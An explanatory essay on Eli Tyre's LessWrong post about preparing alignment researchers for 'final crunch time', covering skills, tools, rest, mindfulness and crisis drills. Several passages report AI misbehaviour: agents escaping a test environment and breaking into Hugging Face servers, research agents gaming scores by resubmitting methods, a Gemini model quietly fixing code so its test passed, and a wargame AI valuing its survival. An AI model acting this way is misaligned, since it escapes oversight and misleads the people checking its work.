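# Eli Tyre's "How do we prepare for final crunch time?" and the discussion it prompted

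## What does the post ask, and what does it assume?

"How do we prepare for final crunch time?" is Eli Tyre's post about getting ready for the last stretch of work on making advanced AI safe. Tyre published it on 30 March 2021 as a question on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in rationality and the risks of AI. It is also on Tyre's blog, Musings and Rough Drafts, and on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for more technical work. Tyre asks readers to suppose that most of the work of making AI do what people intend will happen in the last few years, or even months, before AI can do the full range of human intellectual work. Tyre then asks what people should do now so that whoever is working on the problem at that point is as well equipped as possible.

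The post opens with the label "Brainstorming and first draft thoughts", which is fair. A list of research skills ends in a row of question marks, a sentence about new tools breaks off halfway, and Tyre introduces one set of ideas as "probably bad". The post is best read as a list of ideas, some with reasons, rather than a finished theory.

Tyre taught from 2016 to 2021 at the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. Tyre is now head of strategy at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, which says Tyre has worked professionally on the risks of advanced AI since 2015. Tyre has described helping to run workshops that recruited for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field. About a quarter of their content was Circling, a group practice of talking openly about what one feels in the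 moment. This background may explain why Tyre, in a post about AI, wrote more about rest and courage than about machine learning.

### The terms, and the state of AI in 2021

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, described the goal as systems that are "trying to do the thing that we want them to do". One of his examples is the algorithm that picks the next YouTube video. If its goal is to keep people watching, it may do that very well without improving their lives.

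The example also shows why people in the field distinguish alignment from capabilities, meaning what an AI system can do. A system can become more capable without becoming better aligned. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Tyre uses the two terms almost interchangeably.

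Interpretability is a set of methods for finding out what a neural network is computing inside. These methods are needed because a network's behaviour comes from training, not from code that engineers write line by line. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, and nobody can tell how it does so just by reading them.

In March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT was released, the best-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-3. It could write fluent paragraphs and short pieces of code but often made mistakes when a task took several steps of reasoning. Tyre thought the AI systems of the time were so limited, and their environments so constrained, that it was unclear how much anyone could learn from them about aligning a superintelligence. Partly for this reason, most alignment research was abstract and theoretical.

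### The argument

Tyre starts from a claim that other people make, and gives it in paraphrase. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Far from transformative AI, it is very hard to know which kinds of alignment work are any good.
2. As transformative AI gets closer, people will have a clearer idea of what it will look like, and so of what work to do.
3. In the final few years or months before AGI, developers will already have solved most of the hard capabilities problems. Alignment researchers can then work directly on the sort of system they want to align, with good feedback.
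4. Most alignment work will therefore happen in that final period.

Much of the argument depends on researchers getting better feedback as AGI gets closer. Suppose a researcher in 2021 had a method for catching an AI that hides its mistakes from the people checking it. No AI at the time could hide its mistakes very well, so the researcher could argue for the method, or try to prove something about a simplified model of it, but couldn't test it properly. A few months before AGI, the same researcher could run the test and perhaps know the same day whether the method had failed.

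People usually conclude that if the critical research comes later, research today is valuable mainly because it gives later researchers something to build on. Tyre does not dispute that, but points out that "progress in the field" is only one of the things that would help them. They could inherit an excellent body of theory and still be short of sleep, ignorant of computer security, or slow to adopt new tools. Tyre concludes that if the critical research does come later, the job in 2021 is mostly to do everything possible to equip the people who will work in the crucial period, whether those are today's researchers, their successors or some of each.

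This changes what counts as useful work. On Tyre's account, a researcher may do well to spend a month finding out how many days off produce the best thinking, even though this adds nothing to the literature.

All of this is conditional on a claim that Tyre doesn't argue for. He proposes to take it seriously "and consider the implications". Some of the advice would be useful even if the claim were false, since alignment researchers benefit from knowing machine learning whenever the important work happens. Other proposals depend on it more. Rehearsing for a period in which no expense is too great makes most sense if such a period is coming, although Tyre suspects that the rehearsal might also reveal habits worth keeping in ordinary life.

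The phrase "most of the work" can also mean either hours of labour or the progress that ends up mattering. If thousands of people joined the field in the last two years before AGI, most of the hours would fall in those years even if the decisive ideas were already decades old. Better sleep and better tools would still help the newcomers, but they would matter much less than Tyre's argument suggests. The argument is strongest if people also find the answers during the final period.

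Tyre also states openly that the preparation matters only if alignment researchers are at the cutting edge of AI capabilities and in a position to get their work into AI systems as companies deploy them. The post puts this condition first but says almost nothing about how to meet it. Christiano had discussed it at more length in the interview, where he distinguished two jobs that safety researchers do. He thought their choice of organisation did not much matter for developing a technical understanding of alignment, so long as the organisation did reasonably good machine learning. It mattered a lot for influencing how a particular project builds its AI, and he saw no practical way for the wider world's knowledge of alignment to reach an AGI project except through people inside it who had made alignment their career. He hoped researchers would not have to guess the right company years ahead,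 because the pressure to gather around the most dangerous projects would grow as the time approached.

### Where Tyre got the idea

Tyre credits a piece of writing by Ruby Bloom, who works on LessWrong, and an interview Christiano gave to the 80,000 Hours podcast as inspiration. Tyre does not identify Bloom's piece. It is also unclear which episode Tyre had in mind, because Christiano had been a guest twice by then, in episodes released in October 2018 and August 2019. The 2018 interview, also circulated as *Paul Christiano on finding real solutions to the AI alignment problem*, has a passage close enough to Tyre's reasoning to be worth following, even if it was not the source.

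The passage comes from a discussion of takeoff, the period over which AI goes from being useful to far outdoing people. Christiano expected AI to take a few years, perhaps two, to go from having a very significant economic impact to doing "literally everything". He called this slow, though he granted that most people would call it fast. A takeoff like this gives people a chance to learn from their mistakes. Christiano compared it to pressing a new button every day. A bad press makes for a very unhappy day, but the world does not end until the sixtieth.

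The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, asked whether alignment researchers should concentrate on the possibility of a much faster takeoff, where they might have more influence. Christiano saw some merit in the idea. A slow takeoff leaves many opportunities for further research and experiment, and if that later work can simply replace today's, then today's work is relatively unimportant. But he imagined a period of one to two years when many people have realized there is a serious problem and are "really scrambling" to fix it. If today's work makes the scramble more productive, the prospect of a scramble is no reason to stop working now. His examples were learning how hard the alignment problem is and setting up institutions that are ready to invest in solving it then.

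Tyre's post takes the same thought further, from knowledge and institutions to the researchers' own skills, habits and nerves.

Another part of the interview seems to weaken the case for early preparation. Christiano suggested that a research lead shrinks over time because other people eventually rediscover the same things. Someone who gets a year ahead now might be eleven months ahead after five years, and only eight months ahead after another five. He doubted that his research in 2018 could matter much if AGI is fifty years off. Tyre's post gives no date for AGI, so it doesn't indicate how much of this loss to expect. Personal habits may keep their value better than findings in one respect, since other people's research doesn't make a good working routine redundant. But findings, unlike routines, stay in the literature after their discoverer changes careers.

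### "Crunch time" and "endgame"

The title plays on a phrase of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and of LessWrong. In January 2010 Yudkowsky recorded video answers to readers' questions, which MikeGR posted on the site as *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2010). One reader asked whether intelligent people could now justify doing anything except working on advanced AI and related problems, or earning money to fund that work. The reader asked about Beethoven and science fiction in particular.

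Yudkowsky answered that this was crunch time for the entire human species, "the hour before the final exam", and that the future of an intergalactic civilisation depended on it. He said it might last a decade or thirty years. He conceded that a person might not be able to feel it for more than an hour at a time, and that very few people, not including himself, could live entirely by it. By crunch time he meant the era he was already living in, and his point was about what to do with one's life in it.

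Tyre borrowed the exam metaphor along with the phrase, and asked how to prepare for "our eventual final exam". Tyre uses "crunch time" to mean this century and "final crunch time" to mean a last stretch of a few months to a few years. By these definitions, people in 2021 were already in crunch time but had not yet reached final crunch time.

In December 2022, after users had nominated the post for LessWrong's review of the previous year's writing, Tyre added a comment regretting the choice of words. One sentence had not been enough to explain the distinction, and people who recalled the post later tended to drop "final". Tyre was concerned that this obscured Yudkowsky's original point, that the time to study for the exam is now. Someone who hears that crunch time is a short period in the future may conclude that it has not started yet.

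Tyre was inclined to rewrite the post as "How do we prepare for the AI endgame?", which would avoid a clash with Yudkowsky's term. But Tyre found "endgame" less apt, because it suggests the last moves of a grand strategy, with players competing and cooperating across a board. "Crunch time" suggests people frantically trying to understand what is happening and hoping to hack together a passable solution, which was closer to what Tyre wanted readers to prepare for. Ideally, a rewrite would come before LessWrong put the essay into a book, if it was going to, but changing the term after so many people had seen the old one might do more harm than good.

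Tyre asked for opinions, and one reader replied that the wording was fine, because if 2010 was crunch time, then 2022 was already final crunch time. Tyre seems never to have rewritten the post. It keeps its original title, and Tyre's LessWrong profile shows no later version under the new title. Yudkowsky's broader sense of the term is still used elsewhere, for instance in the title of Olle Häggström's *Crunch Time for Humanity*, a newsletter about the challenges people face now.

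### Reception

Tyre's post ranked 116th of the 149 posts in *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, based on votes from 238 people. Those 149 were the posts, out of 452 nominated, that received at least one written review. Some prominent posts also ranked in the lower part of the table, including Yudkowsky's "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines" at 94th and the introduction to Holden Karnofsky's "The Most Important Century" at 124th. The announcement of *prizes for the 2021 review* describes two clear leaders, a group of six or seven behind them, and then a smooth tail of pretty good posts with no obvious cut-off. A place in that tail is weak evidence about a post's quality, though it shows that voters did not consider this one among the year's most important.

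Commenters were warmer, and several added their own proposals. Raemon, who helps run LessWrong, said the considerations were obvious and yet nobody had tackled them. In one small example of this, another commenter recalled discussions at AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, about an exercise much like one Tyre suggests. They had never got around to trying it.

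## Which research skills and tools should be ready beforehand?

### Access to the labs

Two commenters added to Tyre's condition that alignment researchers be able to get their work into deployed systems. Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, thought researchers would need positions of power inside a lab before other people see what is coming. Seniority takes years to earn, so someone who starts once the danger is obvious will probably be too late. The other commenter, jungofthewon, said policy people matter here too.

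Researchers can also lose such positions. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), on ABC News. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing ground and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Balesni believed the company had fired them for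 putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI gave no further details, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. In either case, the researchers had access only as long as their employer trusted them.

A day before OpenAI's statement, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded staff to give up this kind of access voluntarily. In an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he conceded that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio was also partly recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that is trying to build safe AI and is short of people.

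Bengio and Tyre are partly answering different questions. Tyre supposes that somebody will build AGI and asks how to get good alignment methods into it. Bengio wants the companies to slow down. If enough people left to slow them down, researchers everywhere would have more time. If the departures didn't slow them, the people training the final systems would know less about alignment than they might have. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in the summer, describes this worry in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), writing that many safety researchers feel trapped because less conscientious people would take their places if they stopped.

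Benton's own answer was to join METR. Outside evaluators can examine a company's systems and publish what they find, which may change the company's incentives. But they can't decide how the company trains its next model, so they meet Tyre's condition only indirectly.

### A different kind of work

Tyre gives two reasons why most alignment research in 2021 was abstract. The first is a problem known as the nearest unblocked strategy. Suppose engineers notice an AI system misleading users in some way and train that behaviour out of it. If misleading people still serves the system's goal, it may switch to the closest behaviour that the training did not cover, which the engineers may not recognise. Some researchers concluded that patching obvious failures would never be enough, and that the field needed a very robust theory, ideally with proofs. The second reason is that nobody had a powerful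 AI system to experiment on.

The practical reason would no longer apply in final crunch time, because the available systems would be clever enough to fail in semi-realistic ways. Tyre thought that experiments would be worthwhile even if the first reason still applied, because theoretical understanding often comes after practical engineering skill. People could try many approaches, see what seems to work, and build theory from much richer data.

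Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that much alignment work was already concrete. He had a point. In 2020, for instance, OpenAI had published experiments on training language models to write summaries that people preferred. Tyre mentions the experiments of the OpenAI and DeepMind safety teams, but says they are very different from the rapid tinkering he has in mind. If Filan was right, researchers in 2021 had more opportunity to practise the kind of work Tyre expects later than he suggests.

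Tyre also imagined a laboratory for alignment research. It starts with a sandbox where researchers can quickly combine AI architectures and training schemes, try out safety methods, and use interpretability tools to see how the resulting systems think. A separate AI watches all the experiments and learns general principles of alignment from them. Researchers then look inside that AI to see what it has learned about alignment. Finally, a theorem prover turns the principles into precise criteria for judging AI designs.

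Something like the sandbox now exists. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known failures, among them deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and compliance with harmful requests in disguise. For each failure, the agents worked on a small open model:

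1. Four agents surveyed the published literature.
2. Five more, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result.
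5. All five could see the scores and the code, and started again, for up to 48 hours.

A method's score is the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closes. For one benchmark this is (result − baseline) / (optimum − baseline), so a method that raises a model from 40% to 70%, where the optimum is 100%, scores one half. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores zero, which discourages methods that only work on one test.

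The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each failure, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best agent method won on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favored the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores and the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, and giving agents a human idea to start from did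 not improve their results.

Published human research seemed to help the AI agents. In the sycophancy experiment, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a technique already in the literature. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition was run only once, so the evidence is thin, but it fits the usual view that early research is valuable because later researchers, in this case AI agents, can build on it.

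Anyone with a modest budget could repeat most of the experiment, but one test required access to an unreleased Anthropic model. In that test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, chose the training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had missed most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

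The agents fell short of Tyre's second component, the AI that learns general principles. They shared findings, but they were searching for a high score, and their methods became more complicated over time. Some also cheated. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly cases in which an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result. The researchers note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that tried harder could tamper with the scoring.

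Researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where success is easy to verify, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Capabilities research is mostly crisp, because an engineer can change the training, run a benchmark and see whether the score went up. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful AI will do serious harm once people rely on it, but they can't safely find out by trying. They have to use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the powerful AI.

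That judgement is fuzzy, and Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make mistakes in it that are unusually hard to catch. Training on human approval removes only the errors people notice. In most sciences, later work would eventually expose the rest, but in alignment a company might deploy a dangerous system before that happens. This weakens the part of the premise about getting good feedback near the end. Researchers in final crunch time will get quick answers to the questions they can measure, which may not include the most important ones.

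### What a theorem prover can and cannot supply

The third component, the theorem prover, has come further than Tyre might have expected. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a central open problem in quantum computing theory. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof during the third day of its run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), but he believed it because of the Lean certificate and because human experts had already gone through it.

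The system began with a precise statement that people had already shown to be important. It concerns polynomials that take many yes-or-no variables and always give a value between 0 and 1. Roughly, if such a polynomial varies at all, at least one variable must have a noticeable influence on it, and the size of that influence depends on the polynomial's degree, not on the number of variables.

Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed this in 2009 because they could show that, if true, it would limit the advantage of quantum computers. On yes-or-no questions about random inputs, a quantum computer could not need exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer. When a quantum computer has looked at its input T times, its chance of answering yes is a polynomial of this kind, of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer could read the most influential bit of the input, then the most influential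 one remaining, and so on. Once no influential bits are left, the polynomial is nearly constant and the answer is known.

Nobody has a comparable statement for alignment. Suppose a company wants a proof that its AI assistant never spends a customer's money without approval. The proof needs a definition of approval, so someone defines it as the customer clicking "confirm". Lean could then certify a correct proof even if the assistant gets those clicks by hiding the price, and customers would still lose money. This is another case of the nearest unblocked strategy, with a formal definition in place of the patch.

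Even mathematicians, who usually know exactly what they mean, often get the formal statement wrong. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written for Lean, had to correct 291 that did not match what people intended. In some cases the mistake was in the original problem. For example, Paul Erdős asked whether a certain kind of polynomial takes infinitely many values of a certain form, and several attempts to formalise the question showed that it needed conditions nobody had written down.

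AI review does not reliably catch these mistakes. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, reports three wrong statements that had survived several rounds of AI checking. The agents kept failing to finish the proofs and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples. Agents may also change the question without being asked. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, part of a LessWrong post, describes asking an early Gemini model to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting program. The model corrected the program while writing the test, ran the test on the corrected version, and reported a pass.

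Proof checkers still save people a lot of work. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on Stanford's computer science site, points out that a person only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the informal one, rather than read hundreds of pages of argument. This works well in mathematics, but in alignment the informal statement is itself a large part of what researchers are missing, so there is a strong case for working on it before powerful theorem provers arrive.

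### What researchers should already know

Tyre thinks people should choose what to study in advance so that nobody has to spend days of final crunch time learning a field they could have learned earlier. The obvious candidates are machine learning, interpretability and what Tyre calls the maths of intelligence, such as probability theory and the study of causality. Tyre lists others with question marks: neuroscience, computer security, mechanism design (designing rules that lead self-interested people to a good outcome) and geopolitics, in case the best technical approach depends on the balance of power between countries.

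Tyre also wanted teams to improve their research method by practising noticing early that a line of research is going nowhere, finding their own blind spots, and setting aside the theories they already hold when looking at a problem.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a commenter, suggested learning public speaking, persuasion and debate, which would matter if a researcher had to quickly convince a sceptical company that its system was unsafe. For the same reason, he wanted someone to rewrite the field's main arguments for impatient AI engineers, since most existing versions were written for friends and LessWrong readers. He also proposed official lists of known safety problems and strategies. A team that said its AI was safe would have to explain how its design deals with each problem on the list. Other commenters suggested crisis management and forecasting.

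Tyre lists computer security with a question mark, which it hardly needs after the Hugging Face break-in. The list omits designing evaluations and writing formal specifications, although recent work on automated research depends heavily on both. Statistics also deserves more attention, because anyone reviewing hundreds of AI-written methods has to tell real improvements from lucky scores.

### Picking up new tools

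Tyre expected new AI tools to arrive perhaps once a month or faster during final crunch time, and each could change how people do research. Learning a tool takes time up front, and people who learn slowly may not save enough time by using it to make up for that before the next one appears.

A simple calculation, offered here only as an illustration, shows how much this matters. Suppose learning a tool costs a researcher L weeks of output. Afterwards the tool raises output by a fraction g, until something replaces it T weeks after the researcher first picked it up. A researcher who ignores the tool produces T weeks' worth of work in that time. One who learns it produces nothing for L weeks and then (T − L)(1 + g). Learning pays only if the second figure is larger, which works out as

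T > L(1 + g)/g.

If the tool takes three weeks to learn and raises output by half, it must last more than nine weeks, counting the learning time, to be worth learning. If it takes one week to learn, it must last more than three. With a new tool every four weeks, the slow learner does one and a half weeks' worth of work in each cycle and the fast learner does four and a half, compared with four for someone who ignores the tools. Even a tool that triples output must last more than four and a half weeks if it takes three to learn, so a four-week cycle is still too short for the slow learner.

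This favours Tyre's suggestion that some people should work full time on turning new AI into practical workflows and teaching them to researchers. In the nine-week example, a teacher who cuts the learning time from three weeks to one gives each researcher the equivalent of three extra weeks of work. With more than three researchers, the total gain exceeds the teacher's nine weeks. With a four-week cycle, each researcher gains only half a week, so more than eight researchers are needed.

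John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, said that if adopting tools is the bottleneck in research, then skill in designing interfaces for complex and opaque systems would be very valuable. A good interface lowers L for everyone who uses it, without requiring a teacher.

The calculation assumes that learning one tool makes the next no easier. Tyre hoped this was false, and suggested practising with a competitive game in which people race to find creative uses for tools they have never seen. Other ideas were a flexible research interface that stays the same while the AI behind it changes, an AI assistant trained to help people use other AI tools, and trying new tools on psychedelics. Tyre called these ideas "probably bad". One commenter proposed keeping detailed records of one's work and thoughts, even before a model exists that could read them and point out, for example, a paper one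 had missed.

It also assumes that the researcher knows g. METR tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, so g was negative, but afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

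METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it the next February. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, although neither result ruled out zero effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the trial may have missed the work where AI helped most. A research group that wants to measure its own tools should probably start while its members are still willing to work without them.

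## How should people and organisations practise for it?

### Working without regard to cost

Tyre thought people should deal with ordinary problems such as procrastination and poor sleep now, so that they don't lose hours to them later. Other improvements are too expensive for normal life. Tyre's example is an assistant who is always nearby, so that a researcher who gets stuck can talk the problem through immediately. Tyre had tried keeping a list of people to call, but couldn't justify paying a full salary for someone in the same building, though it would be worth paying in final crunch time.

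Tyre suggested spending a week or a month every year doing whatever makes research go best, regardless of price. People who have always had to be careful with money may not know what to buy when they no longer have to be. A researcher might hire an assistant and discover that explaining the work takes longer than doing it, and it is better to learn this before crunch time. Tyre does not report that anyone has tried such a period.

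### Rest

Ambitious people often work past the point where an extra hour does more harm than good. Tyre adds that people who avoid this may make the subtler mistake of resting only enough to keep functioning. The aim should be to maximise total output. Suppose a researcher produces 4 units of work a day when working six days a week, and 7 units a day when working four. The six-day week yields 24 units and the four-day week yields 28, so the four-day week is better even if the researcher could sustain six days indefinitely.

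Tyre recalls that Yudkowsky once wondered about taking two days off between research days, because his work seemed better after two days of rest. That would mean working about 2.3 days a week, so each day would have to be more than twice as productive to match a five-day week.

*The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) analyses records from British munitions factories in the First World War, where many people worked seven days a week. Its main data are 122 weekly figures from one factory, for four groups of workers whose average hours ranged from 24 to 72.5 a week. Below 49 hours, output was proportional to hours. Above that, each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. Workers made roughly as much in 56 hours as in 70. When workers lost their Sunday off, output fell by about 10% even if total hours stayed the same. Pencavel estimates that 48 hours over six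 days produced slightly more than 70 hours over seven.

This is good evidence that people can work too much, but not that someone on normal hours should rest more. In that factory, cutting a 48-hour week to 32 hours would have cut output by a third. Research may be different from making shells, because a tired researcher can spend a month on the wrong idea, but Pencavel's figures can't show whether it is. He concedes that the data may look almost anecdotal by modern standards. Few weeks were long enough to show output falling. The figures may also understate the harm of long hours, because they leave out workers who were off sick.

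*Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016) argues that a long week leaves workers too little time to recover, so their later work suffers. Anyone who tries one of Tyre's no-cost weeks should therefore count the output of the following weeks too.

Tyre wanted each person to find their own best rhythm by binary search, repeatedly halving the range of schedules that might be best. This would be slow, because output varies for many other reasons. If a researcher's weekly output has a standard deviation of 20%, they would need about 23 weeks on each schedule for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 24 and 28 units by the usual statistical standard. Most researchers also can't score their output every week. The search would take up much of a short final period, which is a good reason to start early.

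Some improvements are large enough to notice without statistics. One commenter went from playing video games all day to doing mathematics all day after starting a prescription stimulant, and advised readers to talk to their doctors.

### What an emergency should change

Anna Salamon's essay *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022) is a useful caution for people practising for crunch time. Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, had met people who put parts of their lives on hold because they saw AI as an emergency. She points out that people can get more done for a while by skipping sleep, meals or exercise, but that this leaves them worse off later. Staying up may be right for someone who has five hours to solve a problem, but someone who has a year should probably sleep.

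It also matters whether people know what to do. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage may be right to work long hours at a mind-numbing job. Without a reliable plan, Salamon thinks people should mostly protect their general abilities, including those they build through friendships, hobbies and wide reading. She thought the most dangerous period for AI might be only a couple of years away or more than thirty, and that the field lacked an accurate understanding of how to make AI safe. She concluded that too many people were burning themselves out.

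Tyre takes up the premise that researchers will understand the problem better as AGI approaches. If so, Salamon's reasoning implies that they could sensibly sacrifice more. But a final period of two or three years is far too long to go without proper sleep, so the case for extreme effort applies only to the last days or weeks.

One reader said the essay had made them notice how attractive emergencies are, since every move is forced and nobody has to weigh difficult trade-offs. People who feel this attraction may be too quick to believe that the final period has arrived.

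### Staying steady

Tyre expected the final period to be frightening and disorienting for the few hundred people at its centre. Some might deceive themselves about how bad things were, while others might become frantic or depressed. He thought they would need a virtue he had no name for, involving courage, groundedness and "determination-without-denial". He wondered whether people could develop it through meditation, or even by risking their lives, and suggested studying cultures whose members regularly had to act despite danger to themselves and their families.

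Kokotajlo, the commenter who suggested learning persuasion and debate, had once sketched a post about how an AI catastrophe would feel to the people trying to prevent it. He dropped the idea because it was depressing, but now wondered whether reading such a post might help people prepare.

Nora Ammann, another commenter, distinguished crises that last minutes to hours, weeks to months, and years. In the shortest, people need to keep a level head, as an emergency doctor does, and can rely heavily on training. Ammann learned about the middle timescale from projects responding to Covid-19, where people had to manage their energy over months while still working out what to do. Success depended more than she had expected on how well they communicated and delegated. She wasn't enthusiastic about intense drills, partly because very stressful situations can do psychological harm.

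Tyre's final crunch time would last months or years, so much of what people need to practise is probably closer to Ammann's Covid work than to work in an emergency room. A weekend crisis simulation wouldn't show a team whether its members can still disagree calmly in the fourth month.

Kokotajlo asked whether any army uses meditation in training, although he suspected armies mostly select steady people. Kaj Sotala replied that some do, and quoted a news report about a study of American special operations forces. The study, *Mindfulness training as cognitive training in high-demand cohorts* (Zanesco, Denkova and colleagues, 2018), tested 120 men from two units. One group took an eight-hour mindfulness course over four weeks, another took it over two, and a third had no training. About eight weeks after the first tests, the four-week group had improved on computer tests of attention and working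 memory. The two-week group had not, though men in both trained groups reported fewer everyday lapses.

The researchers assigned men to groups by unit, so other differences between units could have affected the results. The senior author, Amishi Jha, co-developed the course, according to Mindful's *Protecting Soldiers' Brains*. Every participant had already passed a rigorous selection process, which fits Kokotajlo's suspicion. Zanesco and colleagues note that intensive stress training may itself impair attention and memory, which supports Ammann's caution.

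Later evidence is mixed. In *Mindfulness Training in Military Settings* (2025), Jha, Izaguirre and Adler describe studies in armed forces from Norway to New Zealand, but say the research is at an early stage, the effects are typically small, and military leaders are still deciding whether to adopt the training widely. One of the better experiments they cite compared mindfulness training with an equally long course in positive thinking. Both groups of soldiers got worse at an attention test as deployment approached, but the mindfulness group declined about 80% less.

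*Mindfulness-Based Programmes for Work Performance* (Vainre, Dalgleish and colleagues, 2025) covers work in general, combining 99 randomised trials with 16,054 participants in total. People who took a mindfulness course performed their tasks about a quarter of a standard deviation better than people who took no course. Only four trials compared the task performance of people on a mindfulness course with that of people on another active programme, and those showed no clear advantage for mindfulness. Vainre and colleagues rate their confidence in the results as very low.

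*The impact of mindfulness on stress and resilience* (2025) found that military medical students who had brief mindfulness training felt less stress during realistic exercises but did not perform significantly better. Students who were more resilient before one of the exercises performed better in it, which is another hint that selection may matter as much as training. A researcher who likes meditation can reasonably practise it, since it takes little time and may help with concentration. But attention tests are weak evidence of whether someone will admit that their own company's AI is unsafe.

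### Drills

Kokotajlo proposed "fire drills", in which a group spends a day or a week pretending that a particular event has happened. In one example, DeepMind has announced a system that passes the Turing test and will demonstrate it in a week. Two journalists want interviews, and there is an emergency meeting at five. In a "snap drill", the group would see how many of its goals for the next two months it could achieve in a week.

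His favourite idea, which requires no organising, is for people to occasionally imagine some news, such as a convincing plan for AGI that needs only a thousand times more computing power, and work out what they would do. He expected this to be useful even if none of the imagined events happened.

AI Impacts never ran its drills, but Kokotajlo went on to found the AI Futures Project, which runs a tabletop exercise based on its *AI 2027* scenario. Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session meant to help about a dozen players understand rapid AI development so that they could handle it. One played the US president, another represented the entire AI safety community, and Adler played the AI. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values, and the result was an AI that would put its own survival ahead of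 what was right for humanity.

This differs from Kokotajlo's fire drill because many players do someone else's job. A safety researcher who plays the president for an afternoon may learn how governments see the problem, but won't find out whether their own team can prepare for the meeting at five.

The lessons also depend on the scenario. In one player's game, the US government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and humans won easily by agreeing on a pause. In another game, China was the competent and worried country but had much less leverage, and the AIs won easily. Players can learn a lot from this contrast if they remember that the designers chose the starting conditions and a facilitator decided what worked.

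The exercise has spread to other fields. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a version about animal welfare that 19 leaders of the animal movement played in Warsaw in September 2025. They played governments, AI labs, farming companies and campaigners, among others, in four rounds over three hours. The organisers report that moves by the great powers and threats to the food supply repeatedly overrode efforts to help animals, and that mass campaigns struggled under political crackdowns. The organisers admit that the scenario was an amateur forecast, but these results are still worth knowing early for a movement that relies on mass campaigns.

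An exercise can also show that a goal is too vague. In *Thoughts: CISA JCDC.AI Tabletop Exercise*, Joseph Lucas praises the US cybersecurity agency's exercise but thinks "information sharing" is too broad a problem to solve. He would start by asking what critical information each organisation lacks.

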